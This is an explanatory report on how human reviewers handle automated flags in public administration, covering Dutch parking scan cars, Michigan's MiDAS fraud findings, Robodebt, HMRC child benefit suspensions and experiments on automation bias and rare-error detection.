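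Other places are stricter. In Zwolle, a man with two cars and a resident's permit received two €81 fines on consecutive days in September 2025. The district court of Overijssel held that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026). In Groningen, businesses can link up to five plates to a parking account, and a business that forgets to activate the right one can receive an €82 fine, which local politicians call a "tick-box fine". The city's executive declined to change the system in June 2026, arguing that the fines were often the result of businesses refusing to buy more permits rather than administrative errors, according to OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026).

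A remote reviewer cannot settle such disputes from a photograph. The validity of the fine depends on whether the rule requires drivers to have a permit or to activate a particular plate. A city that wants to forgive obvious mistakes could show reviewers the owner's other plates and permits before they decide, instead of leaving the driver to object.

The study is inconsistent about whether scan cars have led to more wrong fines. In its chapter on the scale of their use, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that the data from municipalities were too incomplete to show whether wrong fines had increased compared with enforcement without scan cars. In its conclusion, it asserted that scan cars sharply increase the share of wrong fines. The data do not support that assertion. It is more plausible that the number of wrong fines will grow even if the share stays the same, because a scan car checks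 far more vehicles than an officer on foot.

### Evidence that does not come from the flag

The most useful remedies in the study give the reviewer information the machine did not use to produce the flag. One supplier of plate-reading software adds the colour and make of the car registered under the plate. If a dent makes the software read an 8 as a 3, the register might describe a grey Volvo while the photograph shows a red Ford. The reviewer can notice this without distrusting the software or studying the plate. The check fails only when the two cars look alike.

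This works because the colour in the photograph and the misread character are separate pieces of evidence. Repeating the software's reading of the plate number would add nothing. Reviewers often also see the history of fines, which is harder to interpret. Five earlier fines might suggest a habitual offender, or they might all come from the same mistake in the register.

Checking the car's colour and make doesn't help someone whose payment is missing from the register. Computer systems sometimes go down for updates, and a payment made at 2:00 pm may not yet be visible when the scan car passes at 2:05. Some parking companies can therefore do what the study calls a "night run", a second automatic look-up during the night. By then the systems should have caught up, and the fine can be dropped. A night run doesn't help when the record is permanently wrong, for example because the municipality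 never saved a new plate.

Breda gives drivers a similar margin during the day. According to Breda Council's *Parking checks by scan cars*, drivers who have not yet paid when they see the scan car have ten minutes after the photograph to pay, and the municipality checks for a permit or payment only after that. This should remove flags against people still walking to the ticket machine. It also lets off some drivers who pay only because they saw the car, which the municipality seems willing to accept.

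For disabled drivers, the best solution may be to put the missing evidence of their exemption into the register. In 2024 the national vehicle authority and an organisation of municipalities launched an app that lets disability card holders link their card to up to three number plates. The scan car can then find the exemption without anyone seeing the card. But the app requires the government's digital login, so it is least useful to people who struggle with digital services, and a card holder who travels in a fourth car still depends on the photograph.

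### Automatic limits on repeated fines

Some errors are visible only when someone looks at several cases together. The study describes a motorist who reported a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to save it properly. In a short time the motorist received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. Each of the nine files would have looked sound on its own, with a legible plate and no parking right in the register, so the repetition was the best sign that something was wrong.

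Such a series can build up before the driver knows about the first fine. A paper ticket under the windscreen wiper reaches the driver the same day, but a scan-car fine arrives days later by post, or in a government digital mailbox that some people rarely open. Meanwhile, the scan car may drive down the same street every day.

Five of the nine municipalities had set what Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls a "circuit breaker", an automatic limit or alert that interrupts such a series of fines. One of the large cities allows three fines in two weeks and then investigates. Another issues at most one fine a day, and a third alerts its staff from the third fine on so that they follow a special procedure. Three municipalities had no automatic limit, and a fourth referred vaguely to "the human measure". In one of the three, the officer could see the plate's history but nothing stopped the fines. The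 smallest municipality left it to citizens to report a problem.

Another large city limits fines to one a day in the same place and five a day in total, which still permits 15 fines in three days. The city demands payment within 14 days and can clamp a car with more than five fines outstanding. The owner then has 24 hours to pay everything plus €158 for removing the clamp, or the city tows the car for another €461. In the authority's January 2025 survey, seven of the nine municipalities required people to pay even while an objection was pending, though some have since changed this.

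A limit does not prevent the first wrong fine, and it spares people who deliberately refuse to pay. But it does not require a reviewer to spot anything in an individual photograph. If it also leads staff to contact the driver, as it did in one of the municipalities, they can hear from the one person who knows why the car was there.

### The response since April 2026

On 9 April 2026, the day newspapers reported the findings, a member of parliament put 13 questions to the government. In *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, Schilder (2026) asked whether such a high error rate made a compulsory human check necessary before a fine.

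In *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, interior minister Heerma (2026) replied on 9 June that the municipalities in the study already had a human check, and that human control did not guarantee against mistakes. This is correct but incomplete. A rule that only required a person to confirm each flag would change nothing in these municipalities, although the law may demand more of that person than a click. It would have been more useful to ask what the person must be able to see.

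The minister did not take that up. He called scan cars a local matter, said he did not know which municipalities used them, and declined to hold them to account for how they enforced parking rules. He said people who were wrongly fined could object and would get their money back. Later that month another minister, Sterk, declined to standardise the rules for disability parking cards, although she acknowledged that local differences can be confusing and sometimes burdensome, according to Gemeente.nu's *Minister ziet geen aanleiding voor landelijke uniformering gehandicaptenparkeerkaart* (2026).

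That leaves each municipality to choose its own form of review, and recent entries in the government's public Algorithm Register show that their choices differ. Deventer, which began using a scan car in June 2026, has officers physically inspect each car before deciding on a fine, according to the entry *License plate camera enforcement scan car parking*. In Maastricht, somebody assesses a photograph after the register check, according to *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*. The national study doesn't compare desk review with site visits. The two cities could provide that comparison by publishing how many of their fines later proved wrong, including a sample of those that nobody contested.

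## Benefit fraud flags and what staff review changed

Comparisons between penalties issued with and without a human decision are rare because few agencies have issued both. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did so between October 2013 and August 2015, using a computer system called MiDAS to search for people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. In many cases MiDAS also made the finding of fraud and imposed the penalty, while in the others staff had some part in the decision. The agency later re-examined both groups, including people who had never appealed, so its results do not depend on who appealed.

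### How a wage total became a fraud finding

MiDAS cost more than $47 million, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency did not publish the system's rules, but lawyers worked out some of them from their clients' cases.

One rule compared wages with benefit claims. Employers reported pay for a whole quarter, while people claimed benefits for particular weeks, so the system divided the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the beginning of February. The agency concluded that he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was unemployed. The wage total was right, but dividing it by 13 made it look as if he had worked while claiming benefits.

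According to Anthony Paris, a lawyer who represented many claimants, the programmers had also set the system to accept the employer's account when it conflicted with the claimant's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, while Colvin believed she had been laid off. The agency demanded more than $13,000 from Colvin. When the employer finally testified, she acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation.

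After flagging someone, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to a mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply. It then sent a letter stating that the person had committed fraud. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the state began taking money from wages and tax refunds. Most people checked the mailbox only while they were receiving benefits, but the system searched records going back six years. Kohl adds in *Automated Stategraft* that many letters went to old addresses. The penalty was 400% of the benefit, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest.

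### What the re-examinations found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency released its results in stages. In the first review, it upheld 1,462 computer-only findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim count in May for cases with staff involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count in August.

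| Count | How the agency made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The better-known figure of 93% covers only the first batch, although Kohl and others have applied it to all the findings. If the final count includes that whole batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings.

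The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still serious errors, because they carried the 400% penalty.

### Did the investigators halve the error rate?

For staff review to explain the gap between 85% and 44%, investigators would have had to reject about 62,000 cases, leaving the 22,589 findings in the final count. This estimate uses the formula for the false discovery rate. It assumes that 85% of the flags they received were wrong, the same share as in the computer's own findings, and that they never rejected a right one. They would then have had to catch 86% of the wrong flags. The agency's count does not include rejected flags, but rejecting that many would have been a lot of work for an agency that had just laid off hundreds of investigators.

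At the other extreme, the investigators may have rejected no flags, and the computer may have sent them better cases. In that case, 44% of the flags they received were wrong from the start, and their detection rate was zero. The published figures are compatible with either account and with anything in between.

The agency did not assign cases at random, and it did not explain in its announcements how the computer selected cases to refer. If the computer referred people who had answered the questionnaire, for example, the investigators would have had evidence that the computer-only cases lacked.

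"Staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a small clerical step. In May 2017 the agency classed about 28,000 cases this way. In August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator "for further review or action", while the computer-only group had grown to 40,195. The agency gave no reason for the change, but perhaps some of the earlier involvement had been too slight to count.

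The 44% figure is informative even without a comparison. When the same agency re-reviewed fraud findings that had passed through an investigator, it overturned that share of them.

### The error staff inherited

Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the 6,872 reversals in the May count, or about 4,950 cases. That is a third of all the staff-involved findings the agency had re-examined by then. Other reasons account for about 1,920 reversals, or 13% of those findings.

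This error was probably visible in many files, unlike a delivery that a parking photograph does not show. Identical pay in every week of a quarter strongly suggests that somebody divided a total. But averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, and an employee who checked the division would have found it correct. To catch the error, the employee had to question the method and get weekly figures from the employer.

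Some of the other errors would have been easier to prevent. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, information that had arrived after the decision was already on file. In another 5%, the agency found that it had not overpaid the claimant, so there could be no fraud.

Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced an agreement with claimants that codified the change. The agency explained in Michigan Public's *State review* that staff now decide every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Contacting people is probably the more important change, because 22,589 of the re-examined findings had already gone to an investigator.

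### Robodebt and the loss of a bottleneck

Australia applied a similar calculation to many more people in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income welfare recipients declared. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the department could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and reclaim benefits for the fortnights that then looked overpaid.

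Staff used to examine such differences by hand and could ask employers for pay records. They did roughly 20,000 reviews a year. After the department automated the process in 2016, it sent roughly 20,000 letters a week at its busiest. At that pace, the number of wrong debts would have grown about fiftyfold even if the error rate had stayed the same.

Manual checking limits harm even when reviewers catch no errors, because they can process only so many cases. This gives people time to complain and the agency time to notice the errors before they multiply. The detection rate does not measure this protection, which shrinks when reviewers confirm cases in a few seconds and disappears when an agency automates the work.

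In November 2019 the Australian government accepted in court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The following year it said it would refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Most of them turned out to be eligible, even though staff were involved in the process.

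Child benefit is for people who live in the UK. After a family's first claim, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, so it had no reliable way of noticing that somebody had moved abroad. It arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against airline passenger data and tell it which ones seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes several known gaps in these data. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records can show that someone left when they never boarded. One affected family had stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. People who flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel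 or across the Irish land border also appeared never to have returned.

HMRC knew that the travel data could only be a starting point. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This removed 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 and eventually found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

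For the full rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that the purpose was to streamline the operation (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). According to the National Audit Office, HMRC moved the check because the experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational, analytical and policy staff had agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.

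HMRC told the auditors that staff made each decision to suspend manually, using guidance. Without the payroll records, however, staff had little evidence to check the travel match against. They could confirm that the Home Office had flagged somebody, but the flag did not establish that the person had emigrated.

HMRC also accidentally extended the period it searched for absences, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout, and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some flags concerned supposed absences from before the child was born. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports the case of Simon Pilbrow, whose benefit stopped over a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, which the pilot's 12-month limit would have excluded. The family had flown out and back through Heathrow.

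#### How many families were eligible

In a letter to the Treasury Committee on 2 September, Marks (2026) reported that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. It had confirmed about 14,400 claimants (61%) as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

The removal of the payroll check explains only part of the problem. HMRC reinstated a simplified version on 29 October 2025 and finished applying it to the open cases on 14 November, according to the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. The check automatically restored 5,327 payments, over a third of those wrongly suspended. If HMRC had screened out these cases at the start, about 49% of the remaining suspensions would still have been wrong, compared with 39% in the pilot.

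Payroll records do not cover the self-employed, so they cannot clear everybody. The longer search period probably also added wrong flags. But the 61% may include some people who had really left. Once the problems became public, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

The interim figures were even less reliable. In January, Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants, or 71%, as eligible. HMRC later found that it had included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Eligible people also tended to reply sooner. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% at the end of February.

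#### What HMRC changed

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the beginning. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded children born after the absence and people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and then another month before its final decision.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Claimants were ineligible in almost half of the closed cases, and that share may rise as the slower cases finish. So even with better screening, a large share of flags still concern eligible people. The month's notice matters because it lets them correct a mistake before they lose any money.

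HMRC estimates that the first rollout also saved £60 million in incorrect payments, and the National Audit Office encouraged it to keep trying such methods. But these savings do not show that staff were good at rejecting wrong flags, because the savings would have been high even if staff had suspended every case that reached them.

### Dutch childcare benefit and the unexplained risk score

The British staff knew why the computer had flagged somebody, but the Dutch tax authority gave its staff less information. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit, and sent those with the highest risk scores to an employee for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these employees were not told what had produced the score.

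An employee who knows the reason for a flag can check whether it is true and whether it matters. The Dutch model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, which the national data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. An employee who saw that nationality had raised the score could have discounted it. Without that information, the employee knew only that the file was supposed to be risky, and had to search it for a problem.

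Reviewers who search flagged files for mistakes will often find them, whether or not the model is any good. If 30% of all applications contain a small mistake, a thorough review will find one in about 30% of the flagged files even when the scores are random. The authority could then count those files as confirmed risks. The consequences for parents could be severe, because for years the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over minor shortcomings, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution.

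Withholding the reason for a flag may help reviewers form a more independent view, but only if they also don't know that the file is high-risk. An agency could arrange this by mixing flagged files with randomly chosen ones. In the Dutch system, staff knew that a file was high-risk but not why.

### Who has to supply the missing evidence

Once an agency has confirmed a flag, the claimant usually has to prove that it was wrong. The British letters asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from a doctor. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, although HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden".

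Suspending the money first also put pressure on people to respond. An internal HMRC report gave this as one of the reasons for doing it, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. This is an effective way to get a reply from someone who needs the money, but the claimant has to go without it while the agency is still unsure about the claim.

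If a claimant does not respond, the agency may treat the silence as proof. In January 2026, HMRC had about 5,600 enquiries open. Marks told the Treasury Committee that the claimants in these cases had not replied to letters or calls, so HMRC deemed them to have left the country. The number of claimants classed as ineligible then rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. By July it had fallen to 9,300 as some people asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC's table does not separate claimants it showed to be living abroad from those who never answered.

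Silence is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent people often fail to reply too. Suppose half of all flagged people broke the rule, and 90% of those who broke it don't answer. If 30% of the innocent don't answer either, a quarter of the silent group is innocent. If 80% of the innocent miss the message, as could happen with a mailbox that few people check, the innocent make up 47% of the silent group. That is close to their 50% share of everyone flagged, so silence is almost no evidence of guilt in that case.

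In Michigan, claimants could lose their case because they missed a message. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him only after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally got through to the agency, it told him he had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. A judge later dismissed the charge, but by then he had declared bankruptcy. Kohl reported in 2024 that the agency still treated such findings as final if the claimant hadn't appealed in time, even if the letter had never reached them.

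Before 2015, the agency counted the lack of a weekly wage breakdown as evidence of fraud. When it re-examined the averaged wages in 2017, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied that breakdown. Many employers were hard to persuade, so some people who had worked while claiming probably escaped a penalty.

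## Automation bias: what experiments found

Reviewers sometimes confirm a wrong flag even though the file contains evidence of the error. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Experiments suggest that these mistakes have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Four causes of a wrong confirmation

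When a scan car misreads a plate, the register might describe a grey Volvo while the photograph shows a red Ford. A reviewer who notices the mismatch but assumes the software must be right is showing automation bias in the narrow sense, which means discounting contrary evidence one has seen. Researchers use the term *complacency* when the reviewer never compares the two cars, because the software has always been right before.

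A third reviewer reads "no parking right" at the top of the screen and then looks at the photograph for signs that the fine is justified. This is *anchoring*, in which the first piece of information people see shapes how they judge the rest. A fourth reviewer looks at both descriptions but, after hundreds of matching cars in a row, clicks before noticing the difference. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

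| Cause | Wrong confirmations should fall when | Remedy this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers know how reliable the machine is compared with the other evidence | Publish the machine's error rate to reviewers and let them override it |
| Complacency | Reviewers have fewer competing tasks, or cannot finish without looking | Ask for a detail that only the evidence contains, such as the car's colour |
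| Anchoring | Reviewers judge the case before they see the verdict | Hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a view |
| Low-prevalence effect | Errors become more common in the queue | Add planted cases, which have a known right answer |

Researchers have tested only some of these remedies. They often use "automation bias" to cover the first two causes together, because both lead people to follow bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

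### Students with an unreliable flight monitor

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) describe the best-known experiment on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the design. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target on a screen while watching several gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button.

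Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The wrong instructions are more like wrong flags than the unannounced events are, because the machine proposes an action and the person carries it out.

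The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. This complicates any argument for removing the monitor, since without it the students would have made fewer errors of one kind but more of another.

The experiment did not show whether students saw the gauges and discounted them, or never looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the two sources were. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they usually followed whichever source was more reliable. The average result was the same in a scenario about an overheating car.

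Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges. If so, the most famous evidence for automation bias largely shows complacency. The scenarios are an imperfect test, because nobody had to work a joystick at the same time and the contrary evidence was printed on the page. But they suggest that people can weigh a machine's output sensibly when they are shown the other evidence.

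### Reminders, partners and accountability

Agencies often respond to poor reviewing by telling staff to check more carefully or by adding a second reviewer. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who did a similar flight task alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the monitor's instructions had no effect, and neither did training that told students they must verify every instruction.

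The only intervention that worked was training that described automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

A second reviewer in an office might still help, despite the result for pairs. Both students in each pair were busy, one with the tracking and the other with multiplication problems, whereas two officials could examine a file separately with nothing else to do.

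Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An official who sincerely reports having checked a case may therefore be mistaken, so records of which pictures the official opened would be better evidence.

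### Seeing the verdict first

There is less direct evidence on anchoring by reviewers in public decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat anchoring as separate from automation bias and complacency. They cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. An experimenter could isolate anchoring by giving two groups the same evidence and the same verdict, but showing one group the verdict only after its members had recorded a view.

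Most experiments on advice vary whether people receive it or what it recommends, rather than when they see it. In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. They had no recommendations in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that participants' choices came to mirror the bias in the advice. Anchoring could explain this, but so could trust in the system or a belief that the employer wanted those candidates.

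Hiding the machine's verdict is also harder in flag-and-confirm review than in hiring. Unless the agency mixes in unflagged cases, reviewers know that the machine flagged every case in the queue.

### Rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. No machine advised the participants, so the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, can produce errors that look like automation bias without any automation.

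What counts as rare depends on the stage of review. When nearly all flags are sound, as the New Orleans evaluators thought was true of the citations reaching the police, wrong flags are rare and reviewers will tend to confirm them. At the vendor's stage in Queensland, reviewers reject about 95% of cases, so real offences are rare. The effect should make those reviewers miss offenders, which doesn't harm innocent drivers.

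*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they report a target (threshold). When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably.

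For a reviewer of flags, the standard version of the theory gives the detection rate *d* and the share of right flags rejected *r* as

*d* = Φ(*s*/2 − *c*) and *r* = Φ(−*s*/2 − *c*)

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0 rejects 84% of wrong flags and 16% of right ones. If the threshold rises to 1, the reviewer rejects only 50% of wrong flags, but also only 2% of right ones.

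Suppose that 20 of 1,000 flags are wrong. At the lower threshold, the reviewer confirms about 3 wrong flags and rejects 156 right ones. At the higher threshold, the reviewer confirms 10 wrong flags and rejects 22 right ones. The higher threshold produces far fewer mistakes in total, so a reviewer who adopts it is not necessarily careless. It is the worse choice only if punishing an innocent person is more than about 20 times as bad as letting an offender off. An agency that holds this view has to tell its reviewers, because seeing mostly correct flags will push them toward the higher threshold.

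The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on officials. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but officials who confirm fines rarely get this feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to see the rare category where it is absent. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

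#### Did people miss the target or press the wrong button?

Fleck and Mitroff offered a more optimistic explanation of Wolfe's result. They suspected that people often pressed "absent" out of habit and noticed the rare target just afterward. They had twenty young adults search for tools among other objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed without correction | Missed with correction |
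|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, a rate similar to the first group's. People used the correction key to fix most of these misses and rarely used it for anything else.

A correction key would be an easy remedy where reviewers decide very quickly. People in the experiment took less than three seconds on average, and New Orleans officers spent three seconds or less on nearly a quarter of the 2024 citations. For a Dutch parking reviewer whose click issues the fine, the fine would need to take effect after a short delay to leave time for a correction. But the key helps only people who have looked at the evidence, and the experiment had ten people in each group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Later eye-tracking experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*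 (2015) suggested that both failures of perception and hasty responses cause misses.

#### Planted cases

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Video-recording people while they searched improved their overall performance, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Studies have found mixed results on whether a second searcher helps.

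Making targets more common has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. They added 50 images with feedback, either in one block where half the images contained a T, or scattered through the task, where all 50 did. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

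However, when the students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the added images. Planting misread number plates in a parking queue might therefore help reviewers spot misread plates but not disability cards, so an agency would first need to know which errors are common.

Planted cases can also make reviewers too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

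### Do officials trust algorithms more than people?

The flight experiments tested students on a task they had just learned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on a decision closer to public administration. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher's performance. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

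Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This *selective adherence* was about equally strong whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special trust in the algorithm, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but one experiment after the scandal cannot separate its effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

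These findings conflict less with the flight experiments than they seem to. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people responded to a machine's advice and to a person's. A reviewer could follow both kinds of advice far too readily and still show no automation bias by the second measure, as long as they followed both equally. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also showed their Dutch participants the conflicting evidence, so their experiments did not test whether participants would have looked for it.

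*‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference. This gives some protection against advice that strikes an officer as wrong, but none when the officer and the machine make the same mistake, such as associating a certain neighbourhood with crime.

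### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The strongest evidence that officials can resist a machine's advice comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county uses a model to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers see a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is above a set threshold, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

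For a time the tool calculated some inputs wrongly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time, so they must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time. They could therefore tell correct labels from wrong ones to some extent, even though rejecting a label took extra effort.

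Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than ones that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose risk the system had underestimated and around 30% of the others. For overestimated scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range.

This matters for fines and benefit fraud, where a wrong flag is by definition an overestimate. The most impressive part of the Allegheny result concerns cases the machine rated too low, which a flag-and-confirm system never sends to a reviewer. The 43% is also at best an approximate detection rate, because the recalculated score is only the estimate the model was meant to produce and may itself be wrong about the child.

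Still, the workers had several advantages over a remote parking reviewer. They heard the original allegation and could open the administrative records, which held correct information even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the extra information and the earlier experience both probably helped, but they could not test this because they studied decisions the county had already made. Workers trained after the tool was introduced might rely on it more.

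### When reviewers do not see advice as wrong

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human overseers correct discriminatory advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, according to the Commission's summary.

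Participants were as likely to follow the fair version of the AI as the other version. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair version, but their own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers called for guidance on when to override the AI.

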